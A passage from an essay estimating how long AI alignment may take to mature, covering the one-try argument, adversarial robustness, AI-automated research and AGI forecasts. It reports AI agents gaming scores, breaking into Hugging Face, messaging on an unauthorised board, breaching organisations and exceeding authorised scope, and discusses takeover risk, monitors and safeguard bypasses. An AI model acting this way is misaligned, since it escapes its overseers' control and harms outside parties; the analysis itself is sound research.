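Yudkowsky and Soares build their main argument on that last difficulty. They set it out most fully in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

1. While an AI is too weak to overpower people, developers can test it and survive its failures.
2. Once it can overpower people, it has an option that no earlier system really had.
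3. To predict whether it will take that option, developers need a theory of how an AI's behaviour changes as its abilities and options grow.
4. The theory gets its first real test when the AI could take over. If the theory is wrong, everyone dies and nobody can correct it.

They compare this with putting a colleague, Bob, in mock charge of a town to test whether he would make a safe dictator. Bob may behave well only because the townspeople can still remove him. Developers could trick a weak AI into believing it had a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick differs from one clever enough to see through it.

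A long record of success doesn't settle the matter either. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but it fails near the speed of light. The only warnings were small, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity probably wouldn't have much trouble if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky makes a similar concession in *AGI Ruin*. They don't claim that the science is unusually hard. They think three hundred years of theory would fail for lack of retries, much as astronomers believed the Sun circled the Earth until Galileo's telescope showed them moons circling Jupiter. They use the figure of three hundred years to illustrate the point and didn't calculate it.

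Their example from physics partly counts against their argument. Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859, and Einstein explained it in 1915 with a theory that also covers speeds close to that of light. Physicists did not need a spaceship to fail before they found this theory. People can therefore sometimes find the right theory from small anomalies, though this one took 56 years to explain.

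The main reply is that weaker systems provide both warning and practice. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says they can still learn from experiments and failures before it. In the discussion below *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, another alignment researcher adds that developers will give each generation of models a little more responsibility. The researcher compares the models to a man named Bob, who will be an intern, a manager and the real mayor of a town long before anyone could make him a dictator. The researcher thinks that if humanity fails, it will have "had many shots and missed them all", because disaster could come without warning only if every model hid its aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks.

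*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* suggests that a weak AI with bad aims might also act early, because its developers may soon discard it and its successors may not share its goals. If it expects its successors to share its goals, though, it could decide to wait. A commenter on *The Problem* estimates that three years of work with near-human systems would make a takeover look about a third as likely.

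Warnings help only people who can interpret them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Titan submersible, whose owners relied on sensors to monitor its hull. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the Titan imploded, killing everyone aboard. People may also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. *Will there be warning shots?* describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies respond that they must build better AI quickly as a defence.

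OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they were nowhere near able to take over the world, so warnings have already come. This supports the view that researchers will see failures before the decisive one, but they may still not learn enough from them. A run of well-behaved models would not be enough to show that the next one will behave well, for the reason Littlewood and Strigini gave about a company's record with software. Their rule also applies only if the next model is just one more in the series, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. A good theory of generalization could justify much more confidence. Without one, alignment may take longer to mature than past fields did.

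### Cheap experiments and willing buyers

In other respects, alignment researchers have advantages that most past fields lacked. An HIV vaccine trial takes years, while a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon. Researchers can also copy a model exactly, change one thing and run it again, which doctors can't do with patients.

Researchers with access to a model can also record everything that happens inside it. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* highlights a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that uses a language model's internal workings to learn something about what the model treats as true, without anyone labelling the right answers. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares calls interpretability an important foundation for a possible science of artificial minds, though he thinks most AI engineers have given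 up trying to understand minds.

Alignment also has funding, and its funders have a commercial reason to care about the results, because few customers would keep paying for an assistant that deletes their files. Software firms had much less reason to make their products secure.

Each advantage has limits. As Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a rigorous study of how poisoned training data affects a model would require training it from scratch with and without the data, and each run can cost millions of dollars. Many of the most influential models are also closed to outsiders, and companies update them without announcing it, so other researchers struggle to repeat results. The commercial incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice, since a system that behaves badly only where nobody can check would lose few sales. Researchers also can't run experiments on systems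 that don't exist yet.

### Alignment as ordinary engineering

Alignment might not need a new science at all. Engineers could instead find and repair one fault after another, as Anthropic did with blackmail.

The machine learning researcher Michael Jordan compared AI with older kinds of engineering in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. People built buildings and bridges before civil engineering existed, and some of those structures collapsed. Jordan thought people were now building large systems that make decisions from data in the same haphazard way.

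Jordan's example comes from his wife's pregnancy. A scan showed white spots on the fetus's heart, and a geneticist put the risk of Down syndrome at 1 in 20. Jordan found that the link between the spots and the syndrome came from a British study that used a lower-resolution scanner, and he suspected that the newer machine was picking up noise. The geneticist then recalled that diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived. A routine for checking where a conclusion came from and whether it still applied could have prevented this mistake without a theory of minds.

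Jordan's comparison is less reassuring about speed. He noted that civil and chemical engineering were built on physics and chemistry, while the new discipline would be built on ideas such as data, uncertainty and inference. Those ideas already existed, but engineers lacked principles for combining them. Barbara Grosz, in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article* (2019), agrees that many people have failed to separate foundational understanding from engineering. Finding engineering principles can take decades even when the science exists. George Davis lectured on chemical engineering in Manchester in 1887, when large chemical works were already common. Twenty-eight years later, Arthur D. Little gave the name "unit operations" to the field's organising idea, that a few steps such as distillation recur in many different processes.

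*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also treats the problem as familiar engineering. It argues that complex, unpredictable machine learning models are in many ways like the large, obscure programs security researchers already study, and that standard security practices can help. If so, alignment can borrow methods immediately, but it would be joining a field that still has not made ordinary systems reliable after 54 years.

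A commenter on the *Non-review* proposes a sensible test of the engineering view. Before building more capable models, developers should show that they can nearly eliminate failures in current ones, such as deleting a whole codebase or lying in their written reasoning. Ordinary engineering may well pass this test in time, because people can recognise such failures, but Premise 1 concerns failures that people can't recognise.

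### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. It is the closest test case within machine learning, because researchers had cheap experiments, full access to the networks they studied and, for images, a precise definition of success.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to see could make a neural network mislabel an image. Battista Biggio and colleagues published related attacks the same year. People had studied how to evade spam filters since at least 2004, so the field's founding could also be dated earlier.

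Researchers soon settled on a simple form of the problem. An image is a list of brightness values from 0 to 255. An attacker may typically change each value by up to 8, about 3 percent of the range. The network is robust on that image if no such change makes it give the wrong label.

Simplified arithmetic shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose an image has 150,000 values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a program multiplies each by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the image a cat. Changing every value by 0.03 in the worst direction moves the total by

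150,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 4.5.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.01, so ordinary testing would almost never reveal the weakness. Real networks are more complicated, and Rando and colleagues write that researchers have struggled to fully explain why the weakness exists.

Most proposed defences failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how critics defeated all ten methods they examined for detecting altered images, then seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, then all thirteen in a third group published from 2018 to 2020. The seven had hidden the information that attackers use to search for a weakness but left the weakness in place. Altogether 30 of 32 failed, but this probably overstates the failure rate because critics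 chose many of their targets.

The defences that survived have serious limits. Developers can train a network on altered images, but this works poorly for large models, protects only against similar attacks and lowers accuracy on normal images. They can also add random noise to many copies of an image and take the most common label. This method, called randomized smoothing, gives a provable guarantee. If a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label, no change smaller than

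r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the amount of noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, and we measure a change by squaring the change in each value, adding the squares and taking the square root. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, r is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Changing all 150,000 values by 0.03 gives about 11.6, some 36 times more than the guarantee covers.

Better performance did not make neural networks robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker can often reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing, even where the network classifies more accurately than people.

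Rando and colleagues think language models have made the problem worse. Developers want a model never to produce harmful text, but nobody has defined harm formally, and an attacker may type anything. Researchers often use another language model to judge the results, but it makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may not produce meaningful progress. The 2026 version's title adds that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress", which is a stronger claim than their argument makes. They concede that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but think the worst case has barely improved.

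They also discuss the view that layers of imperfect protection might be enough. They agree that such layers protect users, but worry that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports both positions. It cites a competition in which entrants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, but it also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs. Computer security has improved in much the same way, by making attacks harder but not impossible.

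Counting from 2013, adversarial robustness has gone at least 13 years without maturing. All seven cases in the combined table were also unfinished at that age, going by their main dates, so this is not unusually slow. Still, it weakens the hope that cheap experiments and the ability to inspect a system's internals will make alignment quick, because image researchers had both. The comparison may be too harsh, since few criminals attack image classifiers and developers had less reason to protect them. Alignment also includes making systems behave well when nobody is attacking them, which is probably easier. But a misaligned system smarter than its overseers might itself search for their blind spots, and alignment methods would then have to withstand that search.

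### Choosing the comparison

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that nine in ten English people suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. An Englishman with tuberculosis can't tell from these figures whether to move there. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. One case belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different base rates.

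Collecting more cases won't solve this problem. We have to choose the features that probably affect the lag, preferably before looking at the lags. For alignment, the most important features are probably whether the field's output must withstand something that searches for its weaknesses, whether anyone can check that it does, and whether people can try again after a failure. It also matters whether the output is a rule or a technical method.

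Suppose, for illustration, that alignment began in 2015.

| Model | End point | Lag | Date for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Routine adoption of ethics courses | 15 years | 2030 |
| Lattice cryptography | Reliable output, provisionally | 28 | 2043 |
| Public-key encryption | Reliable output | 42 | 2057 |
| Computer security | Reliable output | At least 54 | 2069 or later |
| Bioethics | Reliable output | At least 57 | 2072 or later |

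If we count to reliable output for both fields, bioethics gives a later date than public-key encryption. It seems to give a date 27 years earlier only because its 15-year figure uses a different end point. That figure is relevant only to the adoption of rules about AI.

Public-key encryption is the better model for technical alignment work, particularly in its first years, before Goldwasser and Micali defined what it meant for encryption to be secure. Using the other defensible dates for public-key encryption, alignment would mature anywhere from 2040 to 2063. Even this comparison is too optimistic in one way, because alignment researchers may not be able to try again after a failure, as cryptographers can.

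Past fields may also have been easier than alignment because of how people chose them. Christiano points out that researchers often choose problems that look just within reach, whereas people took up alignment because it was important, without making sure it was solvable. If so, even the lags of successful technical fields may underestimate how long alignment will take.

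## How far AI researchers could shorten the lag

People did the research in all these histories. If AI systems did most of the research on alignment, it might take far less time than the lags of past fields suggest. How much less depends on how much of each lag came from work that AI could have sped up.

### The arithmetic of a speed-up

Suppose a field would take T years to mature at human speed. AI speeds up a share p of that time by a factor s, and everything else takes as long as before. The new lag is

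T × (1 − p + p/s).

If the lag is 30 years (T) and AI speeds up 70 percent of the work (p) by a factor of 10 (s), the lag falls to 30 × (0.3 + 0.07), or about 11 years. If AI did its share instantly, the remaining 30 percent would still take 9 years. The formula is known as Amdahl's law, and computer designers use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The table gives the new lag for other values of p and s, again starting from 30 years.

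| Share of the lag that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 22.5 years | 16.5 years | 15 years |
| 70 percent | 19.5 | 11.1 | 9 |
| 90 percent | 16.5 | 5.7 | 3 |

Once AI works ten times as fast as human researchers, further speed saves little time, and expanding the share of the work that AI can do helps more.

The formula assumes that AI helps from the beginning. If a field is already 11 years into a 30-year lag, AI can shorten only the remaining 19. With the same p and s, those 19 years would shrink to about seven, for a total of about 18.

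### What past fields were waiting for

Faster research would have helped least with boiler safety. The Franklin Institute's experiments took about six years of a 79-year lag, so even instant experiments would have left a lag of about 73 years. For much of that time, owners and lawmakers failed to act on what engineers already knew. Progress in bioethics depended mainly on scandals and on action by courts and officials, which faster scholars could not have produced.

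Cryptography would have gained much more. An AI that knew the whole literature and checked every proof might have found the attack on SIKE and the gap in OAEP's proof within weeks instead of years, but it could not have made website owners install the fix for Bleichenbacher's attack. Similarly, in computer security, AI could probably have reduced the 20 person-years of work on seL4's proof, but it would not have increased orders for the secure VAX.

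Molecular biology falls somewhere in between. A faster theorist would have produced more arguments like Crick's mistaken one about the genetic code, and researchers would still have had to grow bacteria to test them. AI might have chosen better experiments and saved some of the 18 years that led to a usable restriction enzyme. Production and trials took another four years after bacteria first made insulin.

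Airlines had to wait for rare failures to happen. Alignment researchers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so they should spend less time waiting for rare failures, except those that appear only in real use.

Nobody has divided these lags precisely. Alignment experiments run on computers, as attacks on ciphers do, so 0.7 is a plausible guess for p in the technical work. But the evidence on what AI researchers can do suggests that p varies greatly with the kind of problem.

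### Alignment problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel:

1. Each agent reads a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
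2. It proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, which is also an AI model, checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trains a small model for about half an hour.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent tries again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training closed:

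(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

If a model was honest 40 percent of the time before training and 85 percent after, the method closed 45 of the 60 percentage points between the starting score and perfect honesty, or 75 percent of the gap. Each fault had three to five tests. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement.

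The best methods also worked for all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

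The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct contest. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

In a further experiment, closer to what an AI company would want, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is good evidence that AI can do much of the work on known faults, but we learn little from it about faults that people can't recognise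 and so can't score.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The best evidence that AI can also shorten a search for something new comes from mathematics. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model needed about 88 hours, plus 17 to write and check a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify every step.

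On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Official acceptance will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication and then a wait of at least two years. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November.

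A model that assigns each open conjecture a 1 percent chance of being settled each year gave no reason to expect two to be settled in three months. The historical rate for conjectures therefore probably no longer applies wherever AI can check its own proofs.

Results are less secure when nobody has checked the proofs in this way. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts after giving a model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One sign error invalidated three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also corrected 14 others. A company representative said that about half of the results had not been fully verified before release, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

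Lean can't check whether code proves what people think it proves. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution.

One of these results also suggests that mathematicians had been short of capable people. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved part of a problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, and a committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November. The proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that with "ten Balabans, this would have been done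 by the 1990s". If he is right, the shortage caused nearly all of that lag, and p was close to 1. Witten expects the other part of the problem to take much longer because nobody has left a comparable starting point. A theory of generalization has even less to build on than that part does.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results.

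The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults over dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

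Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But a second model made nearly all the same mistakes, which makes bad luck and a poor setup less likely explanations. The agents in the main experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well for Chen and colleagues. It could improve a score but could not decide what evidence would answer a question. Newer models may already do better.

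### More code and faster progress

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention, and very little of the agents' work was high-level planning. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments.

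Figures from Anthropic show how large that gap can be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. It found that capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Employees with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive.

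If we take both figures at face value and attribute all of the acceleration to AI, the formula gives p:

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/12) = 1.9, so p = 0.52.

If those numbers are right, AI was speeding up only about half of the process, so even infinitely fast AI could not have made the whole process more than 2.1 times as fast. The estimate is crude, because people judge their own productivity badly and the best model was new. The share of the process that AI speeds up can also grow, and METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

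Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's position has also changed quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that about six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met its safety policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic based that decision on the models it expects to build. It does not think its latest released model meets the threshold, but says it is uncertain about this.

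William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect far more than a doubling, arguing in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research effort AI could supply has been growing about 25-fold a year, so once AI matches people at research, its contribution would soon far exceed theirs. In the paper's model, the pace of research rises with the 3/4 power of the number of researchers, so working ten times as fast takes about 22 times as many (10^(4/3)). One year of 25-fold growth would provide that increase, although problems also get harder as the easy ones run out.

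The calculation holds if the trend continues, but it covers only how much thinking is available, so it applies well to proving a theorem and badly to running a clinical trial or changing a law.

### Whether safety or capabilities gains more

Shortening the lag for alignment helps only if the wait for very capable AI doesn't shrink by the same proportion. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs 20 more years and very capable AI needs five. If AI doubles the speed of research on both, alignment will need 10 years and very capable AI will need two and a half, so alignment will still come too late. For both to arrive at the same time, AI would have to speed up alignment research four times as much as capabilities research.

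There are good reasons to expect AI researchers to speed up capability research more than alignment research. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, and a company can see within days whether a change improves its model's scores. Chen and colleagues trained each model for half an hour, but they note that worse faults may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test of a remedy would take far longer. They conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. People may also miss errors in alignment research that they can't easily judge, and an AI researcher with bad aims could exploit this. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that teams of AI agents find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do, which is a concern for a plan that depends on large teams of them.

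However, alignment has been short of trained people, and AI labour at 4 dollars an hour could relieve that shortage. Developers can also choose what their agents work on. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59 percent in a week, but about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. A company could direct such capacity to alignment instead. Unless it decides to, commercial pressure will probably direct most of the capacity to capabilities, which for now seem likely to gain more from AI labour.

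AI would help alignment most by making the field's results easier to check. A definition of success as precise as the one Goldwasser and Micali gave cryptographers would turn some of alignment's open questions into problems whose solutions can be scored. Somebody would still have to judge whether the definition was right, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment lacked that kind of judgement.

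## What follows for alignment agendas begun in the 2010s and 2020s

Five alignment agendas have founding papers with clear dates. We can add the time past fields took to mature to those dates and compare the results with forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. These estimates don't account for AI systems doing research, which could bring some of the dates forward.

### The ages of the agendas

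The oldest agenda is the search for the mathematical foundations of agency. It dates from December 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released a list of problems. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) includes among them idealised decision theory and corrigibility, meaning that a system cooperates when its programmers correct it.

Learning from human feedback dates from June 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using people's choices between short clips of the programs' behaviour.

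In May 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced debate in *AI safety via debate*, proposing that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. That November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* described another form of scalable oversight, in which AI assistants help people judge difficult work.

Mechanistic interpretability dates from March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) argued that researchers can find meaningful algorithms by studying the connections between a network's neurons.

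The youngest agenda, formal explanation, dates from November 2022, when Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* whether a formal method could estimate quantities from incomplete arguments without also accepting bad ones. One hope is that such a method could estimate how often a network fails without waiting for it to fail.

The table adds three lags from the earlier histories. Half of Snodin and Kinniment's ten technologies were self-sustaining after 19 years, molecular biology took 29 years to get from the double helix to insulin, and public-key encryption took 42 years to become reliable.

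| Agenda | Start | After 19 years | After 29 years | After 42 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical foundations | 2014 | 2033 | 2043 | 2056 |
| Human feedback | 2017 | 2036 | 2046 | 2059 |
| Debate | 2018 | 2037 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2020 | 2039 | 2049 | 2062 |
| Formal explanation | 2022 | 2041 | 2051 | 2064 |

The 19-year column gives optimistic dates because it measures the time to a self-sustaining field, not to reliable output. The dates in all three columns also apply only if the agenda succeeds. In 2017 MIRI began another set of projects that involved more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that they had "largely failed". The table leaves them out because few people now think of them as an agenda, and omissions like this create survivorship bias.

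### Forecasts of different events

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses on AI that automates AI research. Its main milestone is now the superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that this will probably arrive in 2027 and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

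The forecasting site Metaculus has two relevant questions. One is about "weakly general AI", which must pass several tests of language, reasoning and game playing. The other is about the "first general AI system", which must also be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 published AI researchers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The researchers' dates for these two similar-sounding events were 56 years apart, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap.

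The Forecasting Research Institute asked an expert panel about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this definition with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining what would count as AGI.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Agendas that would mature first |
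|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | All five with a 19-year lag |
| FRI panel, spring 2026 | Better than most professionals at non-physical tasks | 2050 | All five with a 19-year lag, four with 29 |
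| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 | All five with any of the lags |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) gives 2050 as the median arrival date for such AI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert considered arrival before 2100 80 percent likely, so the chance of arrival by 2050 is roughly 40 percent.

The expert panels have probably underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

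The AI Futures Project's dates are unstable, though. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a weaker milestone than the superhuman researcher, was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A simple model that the group published in August shows why such dates move so easily. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

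5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) = about 21 months, or May 2028.

Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027, though nobody has measured either doubling time well.

The November forecasts moved mainly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Three months earlier, an acceleration that large had less than a 4 percent chance under even the group's most aggressive model. The finding is important if it is right, but the forecasts depend so heavily on this one report that they could move back. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

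Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the best case for later dates. It uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less, while the AI Futures Project's update relies mostly on Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

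### Human feedback and the incidents of 2026

Human feedback went from its founding paper to mass use in five years, so it is the best case for expecting other agendas to move quickly. The method has three steps:

1. People watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the one closer to what they want.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts those choices.
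3. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, which can judge far more behaviour than people could.

If clip A has the score a and clip B the score b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b).

Christiano and colleagues trained a system by having people compare pairs of short clips of its behaviour. If two clips have scores of 2 and 1, their formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer the first. The method needed human judgements on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours.

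In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT. That five-year lag to first useful output is much shorter than the 12-year minimum in the combined table of past fields, partly because of the choice of start date. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained programs with human feedback by 2009, and counting from their work gives a lag of 13 years, the same as for public-key encryption and computer security.

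Human feedback is much less impressive when judged by how reliable its results are. People can reward only what they can judge, and Irving and colleagues proposed debate partly because human judgement fails on tasks that are too complicated. The events of 2026 also showed that training methods built around human feedback do not reliably control capable agents.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face. A Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting (insider.gr, *Bloomberg*) says the researchers running the test did not know. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying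 to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

Other developers soon reported similar incidents. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

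These failures can't all count against the 2017 method, because developers now also train agents on tasks that a program scores automatically, and that training may have taught the agents to pursue high scores. Chat assistants also behave acceptably in an enormous number of ordinary conversations, and OpenAI's tests caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. But catching a fault is different from knowing how to prevent it. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2, by late November. The release doesn't show that the fault is gone, because earlier models also passed whatever tests their developers required.

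Training models on human feedback has gone at least nine years without producing reliable output. Public-key encryption also took a long time to go from its first useful products to reliable ones, so fast commercial success is weak evidence that an agenda is close to maturity.

### If AI itself spreads slowly

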